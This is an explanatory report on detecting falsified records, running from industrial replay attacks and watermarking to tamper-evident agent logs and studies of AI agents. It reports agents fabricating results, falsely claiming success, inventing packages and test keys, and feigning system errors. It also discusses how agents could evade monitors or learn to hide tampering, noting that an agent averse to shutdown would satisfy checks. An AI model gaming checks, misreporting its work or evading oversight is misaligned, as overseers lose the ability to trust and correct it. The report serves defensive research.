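An adversary who doesn't know how a plant works can record its readings on a normal day and play them back later. CITRIS's *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, a seminar abstract, compares this to intruders who replay a security video while they carry out the break-in. The attack works because a plant in steady operation produces much the same readings every day.

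Physical watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli introduced, exposes such recordings with a test signal, like the active monitor described earlier. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, survey the method. The controller adds a small random number to each command:

u(k) = u*(k) + Δu(k)

Here u*(k) is the best command for running the plant and Δu(k) is the random watermark, which averages zero so that it doesn't push the plant in one direction. The monitor has each watermark value and checks the readings for its effect, which an old recording lacks.

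The plant now runs slightly worse than it could. Engineers measure this with a cost J, which combines how far the plant strays from its target with how much effort the controller uses. With the watermark, the cost becomes

J′ = J + tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

Q is the watermark's strength (its variance, if there is only one command), and B is the effect of commands on the plant, as before. V is the penalty engineers assign to control effort, S is the penalty on future deviations, and tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For a single valve, the watermark increases the total penalty by (V + B²S) × Q.

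The monitor's average squared residual during a replay also grows in proportion to Q. If engineers double the size of the random steps, Q quadruples, and so do both the increase in the control cost J and the extra residual that exposes a replay. The operator therefore has to balance easier detection against a higher J. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues allowed the watermark to raise J by 10%, while *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) used 40%.

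The operator can reduce the watermark's effect on control performance by switching it on only part of the time, but this leaves gaps in detection. A different scheme in the survey scrambles each reading at the sensor with a changing filter and unscrambles it before it reaches the controller. This doesn't reduce control performance, but it fails if the adversary can reach the reading before the sensor scrambles it.

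### Watermarking real valves

Much of this literature is theoretical, but *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) reports a trial on the WADI distribution network. It starts from an earlier experiment in which an adversary took water from the network while replaying every reading that the monitor used, and a CUSUM test raised no alarm.

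They then varied the valves that feed six consumer tanks, choosing a random opening between 25% and 45%. Smaller changes didn't show up in the flow meters, and above 45% the flow was already close to its maximum. The random signal therefore had to be large, rather than small as in the theory, but the tanks still received the required amount of water on average.

To detect a replay, the researchers compared batches of residuals using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Short batches vary a lot by chance, so the gap between them must be larger to be significant. At the usual 5% level, it must exceed about 0.61 for two batches of ten readings and about 0.12 for two batches of 250.

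| Readings in a batch | Lowest detection rate among tanks 1 to 5 | Detection rate at tank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 53.2% |
| 60 | 71.6% | 57.4% |
| 120 | 89.0% | 60.3% |
| 250 | 100% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 100% | 81.3% |

At one reading a second, a batch of 250 readings takes just over four minutes to collect. That is fast enough to detect water theft but too slow to save a pump that is running dry. Tank 6 was still a weak spot even with batches twice as long.

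Frequent valve movements also use power and wear out parts. Moving the valves less often reduces both, but gives an adversary more time to learn the current signal. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra expect modern valves to handle frequent movement, and cite a type that draws as little as 0.1 watts and lasts for more than 200 million cycles. They acknowledge that the method doesn't suit equipment that can only be fully on or fully off, which includes many of the pumps in a treatment plant. Each experiment also had to fit into the two hours before the tanks filled.

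A watermark offers less protection against an AI agent than against an outsider with a recording. The agent normally issues the commands, so a separate device would have to add the random signal after the command leaves the agent. Even then, the watermark can show that readings are recent but not that they are correct. Instead of replaying a recording, an agent with access to live readings could add to the true values without removing the watermark. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that watermarking can fail against adversaries who do this and know the plant's model.

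### Using a tank's imperfections as a fingerprint

Instead of adding a signal, a monitor can look for one that is already there. No tank or pump matches its drawings exactly, so each fills or empties a little faster or slower than its designers intended. *Process Skew* uses this difference to recognise a process at SWaT. While a tank fills, a program calculates the level that the design implies, subtracts the measured level and keeps adding up the differences. It then fits a straight line to the total:

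skew = slope of the accumulated differences over time

The line smooths out sensor noise. The first tank at SWaT fills slightly faster than its design figure of 2.54 cubic metres an hour and empties slightly more slowly than it should. An earlier method used the sensor's own noise, but with a level gauge it worked only while the water was still.

Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues learned the normal skews of eight processes from seven days of operation, then ran a CUSUM test on the skews during SWaT's four days of attacks. The test caught every attack in the trial, 25 according to the text and 26 according to the results. The trial left out attacks on chemical sensors, which the method doesn't cover. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.92% to 10.70% depending on the process. The counts add up to 70 false alarms in four days, or roughly 18 a day.

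In another trial, the researchers falsified a level reading slowly enough to stay under the limit of an ordinary residual test, and reported that the skew exposed the falsification. The skew adds up small differences over a whole filling of the tank, so it has the same advantage over a stateless test as any other stateful test.

The method uses existing sensors and doesn't disturb the plant. It works only if the adversary doesn't reproduce the fingerprint. A recording of the real process reproduces it, so Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues excluded replays from their study. An AI agent with months of plant data could calculate the same slopes as the monitor and keep its false readings close to them. The fingerprint may also change as pumps wear and pipes clog, and engineers would then have to learn it again.

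### Signed readings

Cryptography can protect a reading more directly. The gauge combines the reading, a running number and a secret key into a short code, and sends it with the reading. The receiver can detect a reading that was changed on the way because the code no longer matches, and an old reading sent again because the running number is out of order. *An Impact Aware Defense against Stuxnet* describes such codes as an efficient way to authenticate the sender of a control message and to detect changes and replays.

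With the simplest authentication codes, the sender and the receiver share one key, so anyone who can check a reading can also forge one. If an AI agent has to check the readings it uses, it can therefore invent them too. A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys. The gauge signs each reading with a private key that never leaves it, and the agent and the monitor check the signature with a public key that can't produce new ones. The agent can then pass readings on to the monitor without being able to alter them undetected.

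An agent that forwards readings can withhold some of them, but because the readings are numbered in sequence, the monitor can detect the gap. The monitor should treat a missing reading as a failed check. Otherwise, the agent could forward only the readings that suit it and blame the network for the missing ones.

A signed reading, like a signed message from a car, can still be false. A gauge that has drifted by 20 centimetres signs the wrong level, and so does one that somebody has moved to another tank. Signed readings therefore still have to pass the tank balance. The main obstacle to signing readings is old equipment. *Process Skew* cites limited computing power and outdated devices as reasons not to rely on cryptography. An operator may have to replace a gauge or attach a small signing device to it.

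### Tamper-evident records of an agent's actions

Much of an AI agent's work leaves traces only in software logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks companies that use agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident.

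In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a program that intercepts each tool call and records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. The program then calculates a hash of the entry, a short string that changes if anything in the entry changes, and stores it in the next entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it.

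The chain alone wouldn't stop someone who holds the whole log, because they could edit an entry and recalculate every later hash. The recorder therefore collects entries into batches, combines the hashes of each batch t into a single hash M(t), and calculates

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. The recorder publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, where the company can't change it. An outsider can then check whether an entry matches what the company committed to at the time.

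In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected all edited, deleted, reordered and forked logs, without false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. With batches of 100 events, publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, but up to 99 of the latest events have no published hash yet. An agent that takes one action a second would have less than two minutes to alter them.

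Full logs also create a privacy problem, since they may contain personal data and credentials. The recorder encrypts each event separately, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted.

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an adversary takes over the agent's computer at some point, and they protect the entries written before then, but later entries may be false. This assumption is reasonable for a hijacked agent, but an agent that is deceptive from the start has no honest period to protect. The recorder does have an advantage, because it logs the call itself instead of the agent's description of it. To keep that advantage, a company would have to run the recorder on a computer that the agent can't control.

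Like Agent-C, the recorder covers only actions that pass through it, so the agent can take an unrecorded action without breaking the chain of hashes.

### Who writes each record

To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, develops this idea through an invented case, modelled on a law firm, in which an agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments in one month, under a written policy, and then names three records and the writer of each.

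| Record | Writer | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | the agent | what the agent recorded about its own emails |
| Approval log | a separate authorisation server | whether a person approved this recipient and this attachment beforehand |
| Delivery log | the mail gateway | which emails left the firm |

One email appears in the agent's log with a confirmation from its chat window. The gateway delivered it, but the authorisation server has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour has been lost, so Zhao judges the claim undecidable for that email. A monitor that counted missing records as compliance would reward an agent for losing them.

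To support the claim, the auditor has to match the agent's log and the gateway's log in both directions. If an email appears only in the gateway's log, the agent left it out of its own, and if it appears only in the agent's log, it may never have been sent. The logs also need to record the details of each action. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require its arguments, such as the recipient. From a log that met only this requirement, an auditor would know that an agent sent an email but not to whom.

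From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply and still depend on the agent's own account of what happened.

Zhao's case is a teaching example and involved no agent, but a company can ask the same question about physical and financial records. An agent can't write the bank's statements but may be able to choose which ones to forward, so the company should get them directly from the bank. An agent with no access to a meter's readings may still be allowed to schedule the meter's maintenance, which lets it choose when the meter is offline. An agent that manages a building may be able to turn a camera away or cut the camera's power. The company can remove these permissions or have a person approve each interruption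 beforehand.

Email has the same weak point. The gateway's log is complete only if every email has to pass through the gateway. Zhao accepts that no record can prove an agent found no other way out. If the agent can log in to a private mail account through a web browser, the firm has to block that route itself.

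## How AI agents behave when a check stands in their way

Separate logs, protected gauges and blocked exits cost money, and a company needs them only if its agents would otherwise supply false records. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, first treated that possibility as a thought experiment. Several groups have since given working agents a check to pass and recorded what the agents did.

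### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, describes a thought experiment in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The diamond's owners watch it through cameras. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and the owners want a plan that ends with the diamond in view. One plan keeps thieves out, while another lets the diamond be stolen and feeds the cameras a false picture. The system predicts the same pictures for both, so the owners can't tell the plans apart.

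The second plan involves measurement tampering. ARC argues that the system has information the owners lack, because it has to take the tampering into account to predict that the cameras will still show the missing diamond. ARC called the problem of getting the system to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge".

The owners could train the system on questions whose answers they can verify, but it might learn to give either the true answer or the answer that a person watching the cameras would give. Both answers are correct in every case the owners can verify. They differ only when tampering has fooled the owners, who can't train on those cases because they don't have the right answers.

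An engineer would probably put a scale under the diamond and keep its readings out of the system's training. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* argues that such a sensor is probably enough to catch tampering by the system itself, because faking a reading that doesn't affect its score would take effort the system could spend on raising that score. The argument is weaker against an outside thief, who wants to fool the owners and so has a reason to fake every sensor.

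ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds that a capable system might notice the extra sensor, or guess its location from the owners' past behaviour, and then tamper with it. If the owners instead ask a second AI system to design an experiment that would expose tampering, the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing evidence of a problem that didn't exist before. ARC says these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. In a water plant, an agent may well work out that a gauge exists, but it can't tamper with the gauge without some way to reach it or its signal.

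ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at why the diamond appears on camera. The owners first use cases without tampering to find the normal explanation for the picture, then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case. The test should pass a picture of a diamond that is still there and fail one that someone has substituted. This requires a way to find and compare explanations inside the AI system.

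### The vault as a benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, provides four datasets of text examples for scoring methods that detect such tampering. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements. In the "trusted" examples, which stand for situations people understand well, the measurements always match the truth. In the "untrusted" examples, the measurements are sometimes all yes when the truth is no. These are called fake positives, while an example is a real positive if the measurements and the truth are all yes. A detector has to separate fake positives from real ones without having seen the true answers for any untrusted example.

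| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | the list's reported shine, hardness and contents | the program removes the diamond and changes what the list reports |
| Generated stories | whether an AI in a story really makes its profit target | the bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | the AI in the story forges the evidence |
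| Text properties | whether a text meets a certain condition | three features of an edited version | other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | whether a program is correct | the results of several tests | a wrong program happens to pass them all |

The score is the probability that the detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one:

score = P(rating of a real positive > rating of a fake positive)

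A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

One of the better methods relies on failed tampering. If an AI system fails to protect a diamond and hacks only one of the two cameras watching it, the pictures disagree, whereas without hacking both would show an empty vault. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to recognise examples whose measurements disagreed. They applied the classifier to examples whose measurements all agreed, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model. A method like this could complement a tank balance, which gives no alarm when every reading agrees.

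On the vault dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. The method based on failed tampering did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. It helped somewhat on text properties, and no method beat the baselines on function correctness. Failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in those last two datasets, which may explain the weaker results.

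The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. The vault experiments used a model with 350 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers built the fake positives themselves or had language models write them, so no agent tampered with anything to reach a goal of its own. They also didn't test the detectors against an agent trained to evade them.

### Error, shortcut and deception

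Later studies have examined working agents. Their findings are easy to overstate because an agent can produce a false result in several ways. It may make an error, such as a wrong calculation. It may take a shortcut, satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. It may also deceive people, by giving them an account that it has good evidence against so that they believe something false.

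An AI agent's output can break physical laws through error alone. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote models of how rubber, brain tissue and pig skin respond to stretching. Such a model has to obey nine constraints. For example, the stored energy can't be negative, and rotating the whole sample can't change it. A program tested each model on many deformations and rotations.

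When Claude Opus 4.7 worked without an inspector, 90% of the physical models it proposed passed every test. When a second AI agent inspected each proposal and sent faulty ones back, 95% passed. For Kimi K2.5, an open model, the share rose from 47% to 60%. The failures were errors, since the agents were trying to meet the constraints and nothing suggests that they hid a violation. The proposed models matched or beat expert-designed ones in accuracy, so a model can fit the measured data well and still be physically invalid. The numerical tests found violations that the AI inspector had let through, which is a good reason to run such tests on every model before anyone uses it.

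### Right answers without the work

Shortcuts are common when a benchmark grades only the final answer. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five AI agents on professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Of the 108 tasks, 97 had a grader that the researchers could rerun on the saved output.

To trace where each correct value in an agent's answer came from, a program looked for the value in the output of commands the agent had run and in the material it had read. If the value appeared in neither, an AI judge considered whether the task required a calculation, and the run counted as unearned only if at least two of three votes went against it. The program also counted a run as unearned if the agent had copied an answer it was supposed to compute.

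Separately, they reran the grader and compared the result with the agent's final message. The table includes three newer agents that they tested later on the same 97 tasks.

| Agent | Runs with no traceable work behind the answer | Confirmed false claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.3% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.8% | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 39.2% | 35 |
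| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (newer) | 6.2% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (newer) | 13.4% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 (newer) | 43.3% | 13 |

Among the original five models, the rate of unearned answers ranged from roughly one run in eight for the two Claude models to half for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's figure is probably too low, because 28 of its runs produced nothing the program could trace.

Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand all 63 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that had been judged unearned, and agreed with every verdict. The verdict means that a run showed no traceable work for its values, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent made them up. Most of the values were correct, and a model may be able to recall a number or work it out internally without running code. They also say the verdict doesn't establish an intent to cheat. The evidence of fabrication is clearer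 in one Sonnet run, where the agent admitted that it couldn't run the required software and had built results by hand to look like the software's output.

The false claims come closer to deception, but here too the study shows only that the reports were false. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 55 false claims, 29 were overclaims with no concrete defect behind them. Typically, the agent said every check had passed when its own numbers were already below the required standard. It had evidence that its claim was false, but it may have been careless rather than deceptive.

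To test the tracing program, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs it had cleared. The program flagged 36 of 38 when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when code the agent had run wrote the value. An agent's invented number can therefore look like a calculated one if it passes through a script. The program checks that the answer agrees with a log of the agent's work, and the agent determines much of that log by choosing which commands to run.

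Rates were lower on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where 4.5% to 12.1% of each agent's tasks counted as unearned. Its tests check the state the agent leaves a computer in, so there are fewer answer values to copy or invent. But the tracing program can't detect code written only to satisfy a test, so the rates may be lower partly because it missed such code.

Asking another AI model to read the agent's message is a poor substitute for rerunning the grader. Sediqin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Advani and colleagues in which AI judges tried to recognise false claims of success. No set-up scored above 0.65 on the kind of scale Redwood used, where guessing scores 0.5, and the judges tended to trust confident language. The result of rerunning the grader, like a gauge reading, doesn't depend on how confident the agent sounds.

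### A task with no honest solution

Agents that set up software often treat passing tests as proof that they have succeeded. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave such agents projects that needed a package they couldn't legitimately obtain, in one case because it was on a company server they couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute or changed the tests, so Matter could identify fabrication from the test result.

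In the main trials, SetupX, a set-up system running on the model Qwen3.5 Plus, fabricated the package in all 16 runs when it had no rule against substitutes. With a two-sentence rule in its instructions, it did so in 15 of 24 runs. When Matter put the rule in the project's guide for contributors instead, SetupX did so in 21 of 24 runs, and many agents never opened the guide.

Some agents quoted the rule before breaking it, so ignorance of the rule can't explain their behavior. One wrote that it wasn't allowed to create a substitute, then decided that doing so was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround", and created the package in the same step. But Matter counted fabrication by the test result, so an agent that openly described its substitute in its final explanation counted the same as one that concealed it. The figures therefore measure how often agents took shortcuts, but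 not how often they were deceptive.

In another trial, a security test needed a secret key that wasn't in the project. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test's expected result to match. The test passed because the agent had written both the key and the expected result. Reconciliation with an outside record is meant to prevent this. If the missing item were an ordinary package, a company could compare the installed copy with a hash published by the supplier, as long as the comparison runs where the agent can't edit it.

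Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what reduces fabrication. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent fabricated the package.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, plus a rule that names substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
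| A direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction and the reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

A reporting tool alone made no difference because neither model used it. With the direct instruction but no reporting tool, Qwen avoided fabrication in 13 runs, though it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. Every run succeeded on a similar project that could be set up honestly, so the rules didn't interfere with legitimate work.

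The remedy didn't transfer easily to existing systems. When Matter added the same text to the instructions of another system, Repo2Run, the tests still passed in all 16 impossible runs. Fabrication stopped only after Matter turned reporting into a built-in tool and replaced Repo2Run's own instructions, which heavily emphasized passing tests. The samples are small and cover two models, but the drop from 16 to 0 is too large to attribute to chance.

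The same thing could happen in a plant. If an operator tells an agent to keep a flow at 20 litres a minute and the pump has failed, the agent can't comply honestly. An operator who accepts "I couldn't do it" as a legitimate result gives the agent less reason to invent a reading.

### Invented faults

Of these studies, the one closest to deception of a person concerns customer service. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) began with an incident in a test of a banking agent based on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the agent's connection would "die" unless it handed over information. The agent replied with three technical error messages, as though it had crashed, although no such errors had occurred in the system. When the user changed approach, the agent carried on normally.

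Rodríguez and colleagues then deliberately created conflicts. They told an agent to help with billing but blocked its access to the bills, while a second AI model played an increasingly frustrated customer. In stages, they removed the agent's honest options, such as dropping its assigned character or citing a policy. The agent never invented a system fault in 360 turns with those options available. When most or all of them were removed, it invented one in 6 of 8 sessions of 60 turns each, starting between turn 11 and turn 32.

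In one case, the agent invented a slow hand-off between a customer record system and a billing module, although its instructions mentioned only a screen with a loading symbol. The agent returned to honest answers only if it received the correct billing data early. Once it had invented several faults, it ignored the data, though each of these trials ran only once.

This is stronger evidence of deception than a missing calculation, because the agent told a customer something false that hid the real reason for its refusal. But the experimenters had encouraged this. Some stages permitted "plausible explanations" or hinted at fabrication, and the most severe included examples. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones may behave differently. A company could catch such a claim by comparing it with the billing system's log, which would contain no record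 of the fault.

### Monitors that follow an agent's actions

Other researchers have built programs that monitor agents as they work. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a proposal without experiments, sorts possible checks by what they examine. Syntactic monitoring looks for forbidden words or patterns in the output. Semantic monitoring applies rules about safety or the order of events, as Agent-C does when it blocks an unapproved payment. Predictive monitoring estimates whether a violation is coming.

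Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a predictive monitor. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and the expert labels some states unsafe. ProbGuard then watches earlier runs and estimates how often the agent moves from state i to state j:

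P(i → j) = (moves from i to j + 1) / (all moves from i + number of possible next states)

The added 1 prevents the program from treating a possible move as impossible just because that move hasn't been recorded yet. The program uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, it intervenes at an estimate of 0.86. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's instructions.

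Wang and Wei tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping the agent at the stricter threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning was a better compromise, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

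The researchers also tested the monitor on simulated self-driving cars, which used conventional driving software instead of a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned before every violation. The warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, but the false alarm rate on safe drives rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

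ProbGuard estimates danger from the state of the world and doesn't check the agent's reports. In the tests, the state came from the simulator or the car's own sensing software. If an agent supplied the state itself, it could lower the estimated danger by falsely reporting that the stove was off. A tank balance could verify the readings before ProbGuard uses them. ProbGuard's model also learns from past behaviour, with only 30 runs per task in the tests, so its predictions may become unreliable if the agent starts to behave differently. Wang and Wei did not test an agent trying to deceive the monitor.

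### Training on the alarms

If a monitor can detect tampering, a developer could penalise the agent during training each time the alarm sounds. Roger and colleagues recommend this use for their detectors. Their example is an AI system that runs a power plant and might hack the electricity meters or buy power instead of generating it. Training it to avoid tampering could make the meters a reliable measure of its work.

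The penalty is dangerous because it applies to setting off the alarm, which isn't quite the same as tampering. Suppose that in 1,000 training runs an agent works honestly in 900, tampers and sets off the alarm in 80, and tampers without setting it off in 20. The monitor catches 80% of the tampering. The developer then trains the agent until the alarms stop.

| | Honest runs | Tampering with an alarm | Tampering without an alarm |
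|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| After training, if the agent learns honest work | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| After training, if the agent learns to hide | 900 | 0 | 100 |

The developer sees no alarms in either case. In the first, tampering has fallen from 10% to 2% of runs, which is a real improvement. In the second, tampering is as common as before and the monitor catches none of it. Even in the first case, the monitor no longer helps anyone find the tampering that remains. ARC similarly warns that selecting against recognisable tampering may leave only the unrecognisable kind.

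Whether the agent learns to work honestly or to conceal better should depend on which is easier to learn. Concealment may be easy if the agent can edit the flow readings. If it can't tamper with the gauges, it can avoid the alarm only by reporting accurately, keeping its false reports within the tolerance, or doing harm that the gauges don't measure. Penalising the agent for alarms based on independent measurements is therefore safer than penalising it for alarms based on its own records, though the penalties could still teach it where the tolerance lies.

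Alternatively, the developer can keep the check out of training. Physical invariants suit this well because engineers can derive them without any examples of tampering. For example, they can derive a tank balance from the tank's dimensions. The developer trains the agent on other measures of its work and uses the balance only to monitor the agent, so the agent gets no reward for learning to satisfy that check.

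This separation is hard to maintain. If a company trains ten versions of an agent and installs the one with the fewest alarms, it has selected for few alarms without training on them. Retraining after each alarm has a similar effect. Feedback during ordinary work can also teach an agent what will pass the monitor. For example, FinBalance found that models became worse at noticing contradictory documents when they received a list of imbalances. ProbGuard's warning likewise gives the agent the rule it is at risk of breaking and the evidence for the alarm.

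A developer also can't hide conservation of mass from a model that has read physics textbooks. Keeping a check out of training removes a reward for evading it, but the agent may still work out that the check exists. The operator can more plausibly conceal the check's tolerance or the position of an extra gauge. The argument that an agent won't bother to fake a held-out reading also depends on the agent caring only about its training score. An agent that wants to avoid being shut down has a reason to satisfy any check it expects.

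A sensible compromise would be to train on some independent measurements and reserve at least one for monitoring. The reserved measurement could then show whether alarms fell because the agent was working honestly. Roger and colleagues left the effect of training against their detectors to future work, and recommended tests with agents rewarded for avoiding detection.

### How near these tests come to a physical tripwire

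None of these experiments gave a deceptive agent control of equipment and checked its reports against a physical invariant. The closest physical checks were in the work on material models, where programs tested an AI agent's output against physical laws, but those agents were making errors rather than deceiving anyone. Agents in the fabrication studies came closest to the behaviour by producing false results under pressure, but they worked with software, and their results didn't have to agree with physical measurements. ProbGuard's household agent acted in a simulated physical world, but the monitor looked for danger and didn't compare the agent's statements with measurements.

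To test this directly, researchers could give an agent a simulated water plant, a target it can't meet honestly and a gauge it can't alter, then record which false reports conflicted with the tank balance. They would also need runs with honest agents and worn equipment to count the false alarms. Matter's results suggest running the test both with and without an acceptable way to report failure, since having one could change how often the agent lies.

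## What happens after an alarm

Honest agents will also set off alarms, because gauges drift and valves stick. In most plants, these false alarms will far outnumber real incidents, which limits how disruptive the response to each alarm can be.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that reads a tank every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day. If 0.1% of them fail for harmless reasons, it raises about 17 false alarms a day, or some 6,300 a year. Suppose the plant has one real incident a year and the monitor always catches it, with a single alarm. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

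real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 1 / (1 + 6,307) ≈ 0.016%

It is tempting to think that a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% is right 99.9% of the time when it raises an alarm. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare real incidents are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to computer intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. The tank example gives the same result:

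| False alarm rate | Chance of catching the incident | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 6,307 | about 1 in 12,600 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 6,307 | about 1 in 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 631 | about 1 in 630 |
| 0.001% | 100% | 63 | about 1 in 64 |

Doubling the detection rate only doubles the chance that an alarm is real, and the detection rate can't go above 100%. The false alarm rate can keep falling, but *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a later version of the paper, warns that the rate needed may sometimes be unattainable. For half of the tank's alarms to be real, only one check in 6.3 million could raise a false alarm. The SWaT recording that Nijsse and colleagues used to set their tolerances is far too short to measure such a rate.

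*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. In the tank example, the operator could wait for three alarms within a minute before acting. A ten-minute incident that fails every check would produce 120 alarms, while three false alarms would fall within a minute only about once in three years if they were independent. False alarms often aren't independent, since a sticking valve can cause many in a row. A failure of a second invariant that uses different gauges is therefore better confirmation than another failure of the first.

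Nobody knows how often AI agents misreport physical work, and the rate probably varies with circumstances. In Matter's tests, agents given an impossible task and no rule against substitutes fabricated a result every time. An alarm therefore deserves more attention when a pump has just failed and put the agent's target out of reach than when operation is routine.

### The leak at THORP

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to them. This happened at THORP, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England that dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. On 20 April 2005, a camera inspection found about 83,000 litres of acid on the floor of a sealed cell. The acid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, mostly uranium, with about 160 kg of plutonium.

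Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* summarises the investigation by the regulator, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The leak had begun before 28 August 2004. A pipe had broken just above a suspended tank, most likely from metal fatigue caused by the tank swaying whenever the plant stirred its contents. HSE blamed inconsistencies in the design and a change in operations, made around 1997 without enough thought for the pipes. The pipe finally severed in January 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*.

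There were plenty of warning signs. The table combines HSE's findings with those of the operator's own inquiry, as reported in *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a US Department of Energy bulletin. The sumps, the low points where leaked liquid collects, should have held only dilute acid, with no uranium.

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
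| July to August 2004 | material accounts slightly outside tolerance | staff were not concerned |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 grams of uranium per litre in one sump | none |
| 26 November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a second sump | none |
| 24 February 2005 | 60 grams per litre in the second sump | none |
| March 2005 | large gap in the material accounts | staff suspected a calculation error |
| April 2005 | a new calculation confirmed the gap | managers ordered the camera inspection |

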